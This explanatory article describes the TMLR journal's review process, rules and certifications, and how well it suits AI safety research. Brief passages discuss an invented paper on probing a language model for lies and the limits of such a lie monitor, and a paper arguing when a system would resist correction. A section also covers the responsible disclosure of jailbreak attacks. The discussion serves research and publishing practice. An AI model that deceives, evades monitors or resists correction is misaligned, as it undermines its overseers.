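# Transactions on Machine Learning Research and its rolling review as an outlet for AI safety work

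## Why TMLR was founded and what kind of journal it is

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a free online machine learning journal that opened for submissions in March 2022. It uses rolling review, so authors can submit a paper at almost any time and each paper is reviewed on its own schedule. The reviews are public. Editors ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested in the findings, but they do not require the work to be important. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counted 908 papers for that year up to mid-December and more than 1,735 since the launch.

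### Preprints, conferences and journals

Machine learning papers usually become public as preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post online before peer review. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free server that does not referee them. Other researchers can read and cite a preprint within days, but universities generally want to see peer-reviewed work when they hire. For that, authors need an archival venue, meaning a journal or conference whose acceptance counts as formal publication.

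Most sciences use journals as their archival venues, but machine learning more often uses conferences. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Each has one fixed deadline a year for full papers, sends them all out for review at the same time and announces its decisions together. Accepted papers are presented at the meeting and formally published. ICML papers, for example, appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, a series from the same organisation that publishes TMLR.

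The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, considered both a conference and a journal. They wrote that a conference brings people together in person and can recruit reviewers from the authors who are submitting at the same time. Deadlines also make authors and reviewers work faster. They chose a journal anyway, partly because they wanted papers to come out continuously and partly because they thought deadlines encourage sloppy reviewing.

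Growth has strained the conference format. The essay *Towards decentralized ML conferences* (2025) says that the numbers of papers and attendees have grown many times over in the past decade, and argues that the largest meetings have become "reunions for a fortunate few" and overwhelming for many others. It objects mainly to the size of these conferences and still credits them with rigorous review. TMLR's founders were less confident that the review was rigorous.

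The established journal in the field is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), which by its own account dates to 2000. Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, recalls that its founding editor, Leslie Pack Kaelbling, wanted a journal that anyone could read for free on what was then a young web. Machine learning had therefore had a free journal for two decades when TMLR was founded. TMLR's founders wanted to fill a different gap by publishing the shorter, unpublished manuscripts that would otherwise go to a conference. JMLR takes extended works that build on material their authors have already published, and TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* direct such papers there.

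### What a missed deadline or a rejection costs

Conference schedules can delay a rejected paper by months. Suppose an author submitted a paper to ICLR on its deadline of 24 September 2025. Decisions came out on 22 January 2026. After a rejection, the next option was ICML, whose abstract was due on 23 January and full paper on 28 January. Six days is rarely enough to run new experiments, so an author whose reviewers had asked for them would have had to submit a paper with known faults or wait for NeurIPS, whose full-paper deadline was 6 May. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September 2026, a year after the first submission.

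If NeurIPS had also rejected the paper, its author could have submitted it to the next ICLR only if they had already registered an abstract. ICLR abstracts were due on 18 September 2026, six days before the NeurIPS decisions, and full papers were due on 25 September, the day after them. The following ICML has provisional dates of 22 January 2027 for full papers and 3 May 2027 for decisions, according to ICML, so its decision would come more than nineteen months after the paper was first submitted.

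Missing a deadline delays a paper less than a series of rejections does, but being only slightly late can still mean a long wait. ICLR, for example, makes no exceptions for authors who miss its deadlines. A paper that was ready on 7 May 2026, a day too late for NeurIPS, had to wait 141 days for the ICLR deadline. Its author would hear on 16 December, twelve weeks after the NeurIPS authors heard. TMLR's editors aim to decide about nine weeks after submission, though they don't guarantee this and allow longer for papers of more than 12 pages. If they had met that target, the same author would have had an answer around 9 July.

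These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. An author willing to use the many other conferences would wait less, and readers need not wait at all, since the preprint can be online the whole time. The author still lacks a formal publication in the meantime, which matters more to a doctoral student looking for a job than to a senior researcher at a company.

### The founders' complaints and the launch

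Raia Hadsell, Kyunghyun Cho and Hugo Larochelle announced TMLR at NeurIPS in December 2021. *A new journal* (2021), a blog post from that month, reproduces their reasons. Some were practical problems, with review websites crashing and poster halls overcrowded, but the founders thought others were more fundamental. Researchers had become disenchanted with how exclusive the top conferences were, and critics doubted that these conferences highlighted the most impactful work. Decisions took a long time, the handful of fixed deadlines caused stress, and many believed the quality of peer review was declining.

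The founders give no measurements in this passage. Their point about deadlines is easy to check against a calendar, but a decline in review quality is much harder to establish, and they wrote only that people perceived one.

Two of the complaints also conflict. If a conference accepted more papers, acceptance would do even less to single out the best work. The founders dealt with this by making acceptance depend on a paper's claims and the evidence for them, and by using public labels called certifications to mark accepted papers with some further merit.

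The journal opened on 24 March 2022. In *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) reported that they had recruited over 150 action editors and over 1,500 reviewers. An action editor is a researcher who handles a submission, chooses its reviewers and decides whether to accept it. The founders put the journal's capacity at 150 submissions a month because they had set strict quotas on how many papers each person could receive. If more arrived, they planned to close submissions temporarily rather than slow down reviews or increase workloads.

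TMLR has no submission deadlines, but it depends on a limited supply of volunteers. The editors have also closed submissions over the winter holidays, most recently from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, according to TMLR's news page. Authors can submit at almost any time except, usually, December.

The first papers appeared in June 2022, about ten to fourteen weeks after the opening. That date comes from the ISSN Portal's catalogue entry, *Transactions on machine learning research* (2022), which cites a paper from that month on kernels for ranked data.

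### Who runs the journal and who pays

The three founders finished their terms as editors-in-chief in 2023 (Hadsell), 2024 (Cho) and 2025 (Larochelle), and remain on the advisory board. TMLR lists the current editors-in-chief as Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal, Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, Yoshitomo Matsubara of Yahoo!, Naila Murray of Meta and Nihar B. Shah of Carnegie Mellon University. The editors-in-chief have come from both universities and companies since the start, when Hadsell was at Google DeepMind and Cho at New York University.

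TMLR is free to submit to, publish in and read. The Alignment Journal's organisers estimate that journals with open-access fees, which authors pay to make their papers free to read, typically charge between $1,000 and $5,000 a paper. TMLR can do without this money because volunteers do all the work, according to its *Contact Information*. It also has sponsors, and is legally part of Journal of Machine Learning Research Inc., the organisation behind JMLR and the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

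### Anonymous authors and public reviews

TMLR uses double-blind review, as the large conferences do. Reviewers and authors cannot see each other's names, but the action editor and the editors-in-chief know who the authors are. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* justifies double-blind review with evidence that outcomes may be biased when reviewers know who wrote the paper.

The founders reasoned that if reviewers are not to know who wrote a submission, the journal cannot accept extended versions of papers that the same authors have already published. TMLR therefore accepts no overlap with anything in an archival venue. Preprints do not count as prior publication, and neither do papers at workshops (small meetings, often attached to a conference) that state in writing that they are non-archival.

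The anonymity is only partial because preprints carry names. TMLR asks reviewers not to try to identify the authors. A reviewer who learns a name by chance and believes it will affect the review should tell the action editor, who can find a replacement. This seems workable for an obscure preprint, but it is likely to work less well for a paper that a large AI company has promoted on its website, because many qualified reviewers will have already seen it.

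Reviewing takes place on OpenReview, a nonprofit web platform where authors upload papers and reviewers post their reports. In *A letter from recent supporters*, an appeal for donations, Pineau, Precup and colleagues write that it served more than 1,300 conferences and workshops in 2025 and handled over 278,000 submissions. They list NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML among its users, along with TMLR, so most authors in the field will already know the system.

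At TMLR, a manuscript becomes public on OpenReview once the action editor has assigned reviewers. The reviews become public when all three are in, so reviewers can't copy one another. Other OpenReview users can also comment. Papers rejected after review stay online, while those an editor rejects before review, known as desk rejections, are never made public.

Some authors will find that prospect uncomfortable. TMLR softens it by keeping a rejected paper anonymous unless the authors choose to reveal themselves, in which case they can't submit a revised version. ICLR attaches names to every submission, including those it rejects. Here too, TMLR's anonymity offers limited protection, since a preprint with the same title will quickly identify the authors.

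### Safety work and where it first appears

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model, and it counts as safety work when it is meant to help people predict or control the model's behaviour. Evaluation research is safety work when it tests models for dangerous or unreliable behaviour.

Much of this research first appears as preprints, as reports on the websites of AI companies and research organisations, or as posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss one another's work. The Alignment Journal's organisers attribute this largely to problems with the alternatives. They say traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate the field, while machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in model capabilities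 and often have no place for work beyond conventional computer science. Workshops, they say, are more welcoming but do not offer formal publication.

Posting online avoids all of this and is very fast, but the feedback varies enormously, and experts mostly scrutinise the few most popular papers. The organisers have their own journal to promote, so they can be expected to dwell on the weaknesses of the alternatives, but others in the field have made the same complaint about feedback. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argued that it is hard to get a deep response to work posted only on arXiv or the forum. A commenter doubted that peer review would help, saying that the only useful thing it had done for their own physics papers was to catch a typo.

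Under its statement of scope, the Alignment Journal welcomes negative results but will normally decline benchmark papers, evaluations with no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability studies that only report findings about a model. Such papers make up a good part of what safety researchers write, and they need a different archival venue.

On paper, TMLR could be an outlet for AI safety work. Its scope includes methods for assessing how well systems perform, new ways of analysing and understanding learned systems, and attempts to reproduce earlier results. Some of its action editors also work in the area. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM lists AI safety and alignment among his subjects, Serguei Barannikov of the French research agency CNRS lists mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out the computations inside a network step by step), and A. Feder Cooper of Yale lists evaluations and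 red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Authors can recommend an action editor when they submit, which makes it more likely that a safety paper reaches someone who knows its literature.

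## What the journal's rules ask of a paper and how review proceeds

TMLR's editors decide whether to publish a paper by asking two questions, and both answers must be yes. The first, the support criterion, is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" The second, the interest criterion, is whether some of the journal's audience would be interested in the findings and whether the paper explains them clearly to those readers. In TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the editors describe the first as the most important.

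The volunteers who receive these instructions may not always follow them. According to Cho and colleagues, the journal more than doubled its pool of action editors in 2024, largely by inviting people who had overseen reviewing at NeurIPS. These editors may find it hard to drop habits they formed at the conference.

### Matching claims to evidence

Under the support criterion, reviewers check whether the work is technically sound and whether its claims go further than its evidence. Authors have to fix any claim that does. Reviewers often ask for more experiments, but TMLR also lets authors narrow the claim. This helps researchers with little computing power, who can state that a result holds for the small models they tested instead of finding the money to test larger ones.

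Scaling back a claim may leave a rather minor paper. The editors accept this and want reviewers to recommend any paper that meets both criteria, even if its contribution is modest. They will not publish bold statements without empirical or rigorous evidence, or papers that wrongly claim to be new. Since TMLR doesn't require novelty, authors gain little by claiming to be first and risk having reviewers disprove the claim.

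### What counts as interest

The editors admit that interest is the more subjective of the two criteria. A reviewer who is unsure whether a paper would interest anyone should assume that it would. Reviewers should not reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough or doesn't beat the best existing score on a benchmark. The authors only have to make clear that some researchers in their area can learn something from the work.

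Some papers still fail, and TMLR gives the example of a machine learning class report that reruns a published paper's experiments. The students may have learned a lot, but other researchers won't learn much from the report unless it offers some insight that applies more widely. A systematic study of how well a published method works under new conditions could pass.

The part about clear communication dates from August 2026. Before then, the two criteria mentioned clarity only as a quality of the evidence, although the editors already refused papers that were not clearly written. The criteria now also cover whether a paper makes clear its findings, why some researchers might care and what readers can learn. Reviewers should count poor presentation against a paper only where it seriously hinders understanding, so clumsy English alone is not a reason to reject it.

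The editors specify that they mean human readers. They add that a paper written entirely by AI, with little or no human involvement, is unlikely to meet this criterion "at least with current AI systems". This is a prediction about quality, which the editors could revise as the systems improve.

### An invented interpretability paper

Suppose a team wants to use a language model's internal activity to detect when it is lying. The researchers ask one openly available model 1,000 short factual questions and instruct it to lie on half of them. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a network computes while processing text. On new questions of the same type, the probe correctly labels 94% of the lies and 94% of the honest answers. The researchers submit a paper in which they claim to have found the mechanism by which language models deceive people, and to have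 built a monitor that developers could use on deployed systems.

A reviewer should answer no to the support question. Every lie in the data followed an instruction to lie, so the probe may be detecting the instruction. Even if it does detect lying, reading information from a network does not show that the network uses that information to produce its answers, so the team has not found a mechanism.

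The claim about monitoring has a separate problem because lies made up half of the test data and would probably be much rarer in practice. If one answer in 100 were a lie, then among 10,000 answers the probe would flag 94 of the 100 lies and 594 of the 9,900 honest answers. About six out of every seven flags would be false alarms.

The authors can repair the paper partly by adding evidence. They write new prompts that mention lying but ask for an honest answer, and find that the probe wrongly flags 60% of the honest replies. This result is bad for the monitor but informative. They don't have the resources to repeat the work on other models, so they also narrow the claim. The revised paper states that, in one model, a probe can separate instructed lies from honest answers to short questions, largely by responding to the wording of the instruction. The authors drop their claims about the mechanism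 and the monitor, so reviewers can now answer yes when asked whether the evidence supports the claims.

One of them might still find the result unsurprising. That should not get the paper rejected, because researchers who train similar probes would learn that a common-sense way of collecting lies can mislead them. The paper doesn't need to offer a better probe. Rejection would be more likely if the team had only rerun somebody else's probe on the same model and questions and reported the same accuracy, because the paper would then resemble the class report.

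### Whether interest brings significance back

Reviewers who can no longer call a paper insignificant might call it uninteresting instead. The editors anticipated this. They explain in the criteria that they avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and leave such judgements to certifications.

Reviewers have to consider whether some researchers in the paper's own area would learn something from it, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the whole field should care. This should suit safety topics that few people work on. TMLR says it emphasizes correctness to support discussion of topics that mainstream venues may not accept yet but that may matter later.

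Still, the editors cannot remove judgements of worth entirely. Someone has to decide whether a replication offers an insight that applies more widely. Reviewers are told to assume interest when in doubt, but that does little about a reviewer who is confident that nobody would care. An action editor can also raise a lack of technical depth with the editors-in-chief before the paper goes out for review.

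A more serious challenge is that, from January 2027, TMLR's editors will expect projects to be much more ambitious than a year or two earlier. They announced this in a December 2026 post, *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research*. They argue there that AI lets researchers do far more with the same effort, while journals still judge papers by old thresholds. Authors will also have to describe how each submission fits their broader research vision, and the journal will publish this description when it reveals the authors' names.

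This is hard to reconcile with accepting modest contributions. The editors might only mean that authors should run more thorough experiments, which would fit under the support criterion. But if action editors start rejecting sound papers for being too small, they will have reintroduced something very close to a significance criterion. Short negative results would be especially likely to be rejected, because they may be useful to others without being ambitious.

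### Which safety papers are in scope

A paper must also fall within the journal's subject. TMLR publishes work on the computational and mathematical principles that make intelligence through learning possible, in brains or machines. It lists nine kinds of contribution it invites, none of which mentions safety. The table matches each of five kinds of safety paper with the closest item on the list.

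| Kind of paper | Example | Closest item in TMLR's scope |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | An experiment on whether a training method makes a model flatter its users | Experimental studies that give new insight into how learning systems behave |
| Interpretability | A way to trace which parts of a network lead it to refuse a request | New approaches to analysing, visualising and understanding learning systems |
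| Evaluation | A test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks | New learning tasks and methods for assessing performance on them |
| Conceptual | An argument about when a trained system would resist correction | New analytical frameworks that advance the theory of practical learning methods |
| Governance | A comparison of proposals to license AI developers | None, unless the paper makes a technical contribution |

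The first three kinds of paper fit TMLR well, especially evaluation papers. An author without a new test can still submit a study of how existing models behave, whereas the Alignment Journal would decline many such papers.

A conceptual paper has a good case if it defines a simple learning system mathematically and proves that the system would resist correction under certain conditions. If it instead argues in ordinary prose about systems that nobody has built, it will be hard to place on the list and may also struggle to meet the support criterion, which requires empirical or rigorous evidence. Narrowing the claim may also help here, for example by arguing that a system with certain properties would resist correction, without asserting that future systems will have those properties.

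Governance papers have the weakest case. A comparison of licensing proposals, for example, is about law and institutions and has little to do with the principles of learning. A technical method that supports governance is more promising, such as a way to estimate a model's training compute from hardware records. Surveys can also qualify if they draw new connections, highlight trends or suggest open problems.

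An action editor can immediately reject even a paper that fits the list if the journal doesn't have reviewers who know enough about the subject. TMLR says its editors have no preference between theory and applications, but they need an action editor who is qualified to handle the paper. These requirements matter most for work that borrows heavily from philosophy, law or security.

### Rules on reuse, quotas and AI

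TMLR bars authors from reusing text, figures or results from a paper that another peer-reviewed archival venue has published or accepted, or is currently reviewing. A team with a paper under review at NeurIPS therefore can't submit it to TMLR as a backup. Authors also can't expand a short conference paper into a longer TMLR version with the full experiments.

This rule does not affect most safety researchers who publish online first, since preprints are acceptable. Blog posts and reports on company websites should be as well, because neither appears in a peer-reviewed archival venue. If part of a project has already appeared at a conference, the authors need results that they have not published there.

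Since June 2026 authors have faced annual quotas too. Jessica (2026) wrote in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog, that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and was now receiving that many every 19. Under the quotas, each author starts the year with a budget of 2. A submission with one author uses 1, and a submission with more authors uses less of each author's budget.

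The method comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, a paper by one of TMLR's editors-in-chief. He objects to a flat limit because it charges every member of a large team as much as somebody working alone, and because a supervisor who reaches the limit can block junior colleagues from submitting. Dividing the cost equally would be too generous in the other direction, since authors could obtain a much larger allowance by adding names. His formula sits in between. In the form TMLR uses, a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

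1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

where the number *p* controls how quickly the cost falls. TMLR allows two papers a year to someone who always writes alone and nine to someone whose papers always have nine authors, which implies a *p* of about 0.54. A paper with five authors then costs each of them about 0.32, so a researcher who always works in teams of five can submit six papers a year. Reviewers and action editors get double the allowance. All authors need enough budget left, and rejected papers count, including desk rejections.

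Shah points out that authors can still gain by padding their author lists whenever *p* is below 1. In the model he uses, the lead author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit, so nine such papers would earn the lead author 3.2 units, compared with 2 for two solo papers. TMLR has therefore accepted some risk of padding to give large teams more room. Few safety researchers are likely to reach the limit, but an independent researcher who writes alone could do so quickly.

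The rules on using AI are less exact. Authors may use language models as general tools, but they remain responsible for everything in the paper, including any plagiarism or fabricated facts, and they can't list a model as an author. TMLR requires a first-page footnote if they used such a tool to help write the paper, and expects the ideas, claims and results to come from people. Cho and colleagues say they wrote a formal policy in 2024 because of a handful of suspicious cases, although they had not confidently confirmed any abuse.

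That expectation looks hard to maintain when researchers use AI to propose experiments and analyse results. The editors now seem more concerned with whether authors understand their own work. In September 2026, TMLR reported that Shah had invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for desk rejection, and that most could not answer basic or technical questions. These papers already looked weak, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is among submissions in general. From January 2027, some authors will have to complete an automated interview before their papers can go to full review.

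### From submission to the first reviews

Every author needs an OpenReview profile before submitting a paper. The authors upload an anonymous manuscript in the journal's format and recommend action editors. They also declare their funding and competing interests, which TMLR keeps from the reviewers until the editors have decided on the paper. The editors plan to relax the anonymity rules in 2027 so that authors can submit interactive material and working systems that the public can use.

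The editors-in-chief aim to assign an action editor within a week. The action editor then has a week to decide whether the paper is suitable for review. Clear reasons for desk rejection include revealing the authors' identities, altering the journal's template, and overlapping with work published or under review elsewhere. TMLR tells action editors to consult the editors-in-chief on less obvious cases, such as a doubtful fit with the journal's scope.

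If the paper passes, it becomes public and the action editor assigns at least three reviewers. Most come from the journal's own pool, where by default each person reviews up to six papers a year, one at a time. Action editors can also invite an outside expert for a single paper, and other OpenReview users can volunteer. These options could help a safety paper on a narrow subject, provided the action editor checks that any volunteer has the right expertise and no conflict of interest.

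Reviewers have two weeks to review a paper of up to 12 pages. On the review form, they summarise the contribution and answer yes or no to each acceptance question, with reasons. They then list the changes they want and mark each as either critical to their recommendation or just an improvement. For the probe paper, this would show whether a reviewer requires a test on a second model or would just like to see one.

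TMLR does not ask reviewers for a score or a recommendation at this point because the editors want them to keep an open mind while they talk to the authors. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or look up notation, but they must read the paper and form their own opinion.

Since July 2026, each submission has also received one AI-written review as an experiment. This review covers only soundness, so it bears on the support criterion, and people still judge interest. Ten days before the editors announced this, Jessica wrote about AI review in general and distinguished checks for basic failures, such as invented citations, from checks that treat some feature of a paper as a sign of good science. She expects authors to shift their effort towards whatever scores well with the tools and away from better theory and exploratory work. That would harm interpretability research, where much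 work starts with exploration.

### Discussion, decision and resubmission

Authors can read each review as soon as it arrives, while the reviewers and the public wait until all three are in. The discussion then lasts between two and four weeks. Authors can reply and upload revised manuscripts as often as they need, although the editors advise them to respond within two weeks of the third review. The action editor can also ask authors to respond to comments from other OpenReview users.

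This leaves time to run the probe paper's extra test and show the reviewers the result. After at least two weeks, each reviewer gives the action editor a recommendation of accept, lean accept, lean reject or reject. The action editor should make the final decision within a week of receiving the recommendations.

The rules allow up to nine weeks for these steps: one to assign the action editor, one to check the paper and assign reviewers, two for the reviews, four for the discussion and one for the decision. People often miss these deadlines. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an audit of OpenReview records, found a median of 45 days between the third review and the decision, ten days longer than the stated maximum of five weeks.

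The action editor can make one of three decisions:

- accept the paper as it is;
- accept it with minor revisions, which the action editor checks in the final version;
- reject it, and indicate whether the journal would consider a significantly revised version.

At TMLR, authors who need to make large changes have to submit again, whereas some journals have a fourth option of asking for major revisions and keeping the paper under review. When they resubmit, authors link to the rejected version and describe their changes. Only the action editor receives the link, which protects the authors' anonymity. The action editor can ask the same reviewers to return.

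Resubmitting seems to take little effort, but it probably counts toward the annual quota because TMLR treats the revised paper as a new submission. If so, a solo author who is not a reviewer would use the whole year's quota on one paper and one resubmission. The rejected version also stays online. A paper that its authors withdraw before the decision stays online too, marked as withdrawn and with their reason. Authors who doubt that their paper is ready therefore can't get it reviewed and then remove it from public view.

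### Long papers and appendices

A paper can be any length that its content justifies. If the main text exceeds 12 pages, excluding references and appendices, reviewers get four weeks instead of two. This nominally raises the maximum from nine weeks to eleven, but the editors warn that they don't enforce their usual timetable for long submissions.

Authors can avoid the slower timetable by moving material into an appendix. However, TMLR lets each reviewer decide whether to read appendices and supplementary files such as data and code, so all three reviewers could recommend a paper without having checked a proof in an appendix.

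This matters a lot for safety papers, which often put their evidence in an appendix. An evaluation may have a short main text followed by dozens of pages of prompts, grading instructions and examples of model behaviour. If the main claim depends on how the researchers graded the answers, a reviewer who skips the grading instructions can't properly judge whether the evidence supports it. A careful author would keep such details in the main text and accept a longer wait. Readers of an accepted paper shouldn't assume that anyone reviewed its appendix.

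### Changes after acceptance

TMLR publishes an accepted paper once the authors have submitted the final version and the action editor has checked it. The paper links to its reviews, so readers can see what the reviewers questioned and what the authors changed. After publication, the text can be changed only in exceptional cases, and the authors must ask the editors-in-chief and explain why they did not make the change earlier.

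If the editors agree to a significant change, the authors should describe it in a section at the end of the paper. The editors also post a public comment, and all earlier versions remain available. The authors or the editors can start a retraction, and the editors may retract a paper whose findings turn out to be wrong, even if the mistake was honest. In that case the paper stays online with a notice.

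A fixed text helps anyone who wants to cite a result, but it is awkward for evaluations. A test of dangerous capabilities may be out of date within months, when developers release stronger models, and the authors can't add new scores to the published paper. They could update their preprint, which the journal does not control, or write a second paper, but the second paper could not reuse the text, figures or results of the first.

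### Papers that disclose attacks

Some safety research describes ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. If such work carries a significant risk of harm, TMLR requires a broader impact statement that covers the possible benefits and harms and how to reduce the risk. TMLR also expects authors who present a new attack to offer defences or other mitigations, as is standard in computer security.

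A reviewer can ask for a statement if the paper lacks one or has an inadequate one, and the action editor can make it a condition of publication. The action editor can also bring in a reviewer with expertise in ethics, or refer the paper to the editors-in-chief if no statement would make it acceptable. The editors reserve the right to reject papers that violate key ethical principles, but say they will do so only in rare situations.

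However, most of this happens after the attack has become public. The manuscript goes online when the action editor approves it for review, which should be within two weeks of submission and before any reviewer has assessed the harm statement. From submission, the paper also carries a licence that lets others copy and share it. If the reviewers later decide that the attack is too dangerous to publish, rejecting the paper won't remove it. Only a desk rejection keeps a manuscript private, so the action editor's initial check is the journal's only real chance to stop a dangerous disclosure.

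Authors should therefore tell the affected developers about the attack before submitting and give them time to fix it, as they might before posting a preprint. A researcher who has already published the attack loses nothing further by sending it to TMLR, but one who wants confidential advice on whether to publish will not get it from the reviewers.

Authors could also leave out the most dangerous details. For example, they could report how often a jailbreak worked and describe the general approach without printing prompts that anyone could copy. Reviewers might then object, with good grounds under the support criterion, that they can't verify the result. The authors would have to find other evidence that the attack works or claim less for it.

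## Certifications and the route to conference presentation

TMLR awards certifications to highlight some of its accepted papers, and three of these certifications also let authors present their work at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. TMLR automatically considers every accepted paper for certification, so authors don't apply.

### What each certification marks

| Certification | What it marks | Who decides |
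|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | Exceptional quality and broad significance for the field | All the editors-in-chief together |
| Featured | Very high quality, with a significant and novel contribution | An action editor nominates the paper and at least one editor-in-chief approves |
| Survey | An exceptionally thorough or insightful survey | As for Featured |
| Reproducibility | A reproduction of published work that adds substantial analysis or experiments | As for Featured |
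| J2C | Suitability for the Journal-to-Conference track | The reviewers and the action editor |
| Expert | An author whom the journal rates highly as a reviewer | The journal, from its records of reviewers |

The editors define the top two labels by comparison with conferences. A Featured paper is one that a leading conference would probably have selected for a talk or a spotlight, while most accepted papers get only a poster. The Outstanding Certification is equivalent to a best paper award. The editors can give it a year or more after publication, which leaves time to see how other researchers respond to the paper.

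TMLR gave the award four times through the end of 2025. According to its news page, the first went to *A Generalist Agent* in July 2023, a paper about a single network that DeepMind trained on hundreds of tasks. Two more papers received it in December 2024. The 2025 award went to *Mantis*, a paper on training models to work with several images at once.

To earn a Reproducibility Certification, a paper must check a published result and add something substantial, such as new baselines for comparison or ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time. Action editors may apply the label rather loosely. TMLR's digest of 11 January 2026 lists it for *BrowserAgent*, whose title describes a way to build web-browsing agents and doesn't suggest a reproduction.

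The Expert Certification rewards an author for good reviewing, so despite its name, it is not evidence that experts were impressed by the paper. The reviewer guidelines list it among the labels that reviewers recommend, which makes little sense because double-blind review hides authors' identities from reviewers. The editorial policies describe it as a separate process, which is more plausible.

A paper can hold more than one certification. TMLR's digest of 26 October 2025 lists both Survey and Expert Certifications for *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a paper on how closely the internal representations of different minds and machines agree.

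### How many papers receive one

Cho and colleagues counted 28 Survey Certifications in 2024, up from 14 in 2023, and 22 Reproducibility Certifications, up from 8. They give 33 Featured papers for "2023" and 22 for "2022", but these years look like misprints for 2024 and 2023. Their report covers 2024, and after calling the increase in Featured papers significant, they write that "the same is true" of the other two labels and compare 2024 with 2023.

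The number of papers TMLR published also suggests that the years are misprinted. It published roughly 280 papers in 2022, 550 in 2023 and 908 in 2024. With the years as printed, the editors would have featured about 8% of papers in 2022 and 6% in 2023. With the corrected years, the shares are 4% in 2023 and 3.6% in 2024. The French computer science laboratory LIG puts the share at about 3% in *Featured Certification Award de TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research)* (2026), an announcement about a paper that one of its doctoral students co-wrote. That figure fits the corrected years better, but it is second-hand and more recent, so it doesn't confirm the misprint.

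If the correction is right, the number of Featured papers grew by half in 2024 while the journal grew by about 65%, so an accepted paper's chance of being featured fell slightly. The number of certified surveys and reproductions grew faster than the journal. Even so, the three labels together went to at most 83 of the 908 papers, or about 9%.

Some papers get a label late. When the editors chose the 2024 Outstanding papers, they also gave three other finalists a Featured Certification retroactively.

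### How the conferences opened to TMLR papers

TMLR doesn't hold a meeting of its own. In July 2023 it launched the TMLR Infinite Conference, a website for videos of its papers, but authors still need a conference to meet other researchers and discuss their work. The large conferences took three years to open fully to TMLR papers.

The joint scheme did not initially include TMLR, which had published its first papers only two months before the scheme was announced on 30 August 2022. In *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, Naila Murray (2022) invited JMLR authors to present their papers at NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 or ICML 2023. The boards of the three conferences had agreed to try this for one cycle. They took the idea from natural language processing, where authors can present their papers from the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*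 at the field's conferences.

Smaller conferences were quicker to work with TMLR. In August and September 2023, its papers appeared in the journal tracks of CoLLAs, a conference on lifelong learning, and AutoML, a conference on automating the design of learning systems. By the end of 2024, the journal also had partnerships with conferences on reinforcement learning and learning from graphs, and with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. TMLR gives an event certification to papers presented through these partnerships.

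ICLR was the first of the three large conferences to open to TMLR papers. In October 2023, *Authors of TMLR publications with Featured and Outstanding Certifications at ICLR 2024* (Yue, Chaudhuri et al., 2023) invited researchers whose papers had either certification to present posters in Vienna. The announcement described this as an experiment, separate from the joint track. Because the editors feature so few papers, the invitation could help only a small fraction of TMLR's authors.

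For ICLR 2025, the organisers spent several months asking action editors whether each submission would suit the conference. They planned to combine the answers with the reviews, the reviewers' scores and the two certifications, and expected to invite about 100 papers. A paper could be up to two years old, as long as its authors had not presented it at an earlier ICLR or a similar conference.

Cho and colleagues later reported that 75 papers were selected. They give this number just after describing invitations to papers without a certification, so the apparent shortfall may be because the count excludes Featured and Outstanding papers. If so, the total could have been close to 100.

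TMLR joined the joint track and introduced the J2C Certification on 21 October 2025, too late to affect NeurIPS that December. *Bridging Journals and the NeurIPS Community* (NeurIPS, 2025) listed 34 journal papers, with 14 from JMLR, 20 from the *Annals of Statistics* and none from TMLR.

TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* is out of date on this subject. It still says that the journal has no such agreements with NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR but would like them.

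### The current rules

Under the rules that ICLR publishes for the track, authors can ask to present a TMLR paper if it meets four conditions:

- TMLR published the final version on or after 1 January 2025;
- the paper has a J2C, Featured or Outstanding Certification;
- the authors have not already published its contributions at a conference;
- the authors have not already presented it through the track.

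A Survey or Reproducibility Certification alone isn't enough. JMLR papers don't need a certification of any kind, although they compete for the same places.

The ban on work already published at a conference mainly affects JMLR authors, since TMLR wouldn't have accepted such a paper.

The publication window moves forward by a year every 1 January. An earlier version of the rules on NeurIPS's website started the window on 1 January 2024. The organisers describe the limit as at most two years, but authors have almost two years to present a paper that TMLR publishes in early January and only about one year if it comes out in late December.

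This could soon affect papers from 2025. The last request deadline for a 2026 conference was 26 September, for NeurIPS. If ICLR 2027 sets its deadline after New Year, as ICLR 2026 did, the window will by then start on 1 January 2026, and 2025 papers that have not yet been presented will no longer be eligible.

The organisers check only that the paper is eligible, without reviewing it again, and accept every valid request until the conference has filled its 150 places. The three conferences together offer 450 places a year, about half the number of papers TMLR published in 2024, and some of those places go to JMLR authors. Authors who want to present at a particular conference should therefore ask early.

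TMLR papers presented at a conference normally get a poster. They do not appear in the conference's proceedings, so a paper presented at NeurIPS remains a TMLR publication and its authors can't also list it as a NeurIPS paper. This may be a serious drawback for someone whose employer counts only papers at the large conferences.

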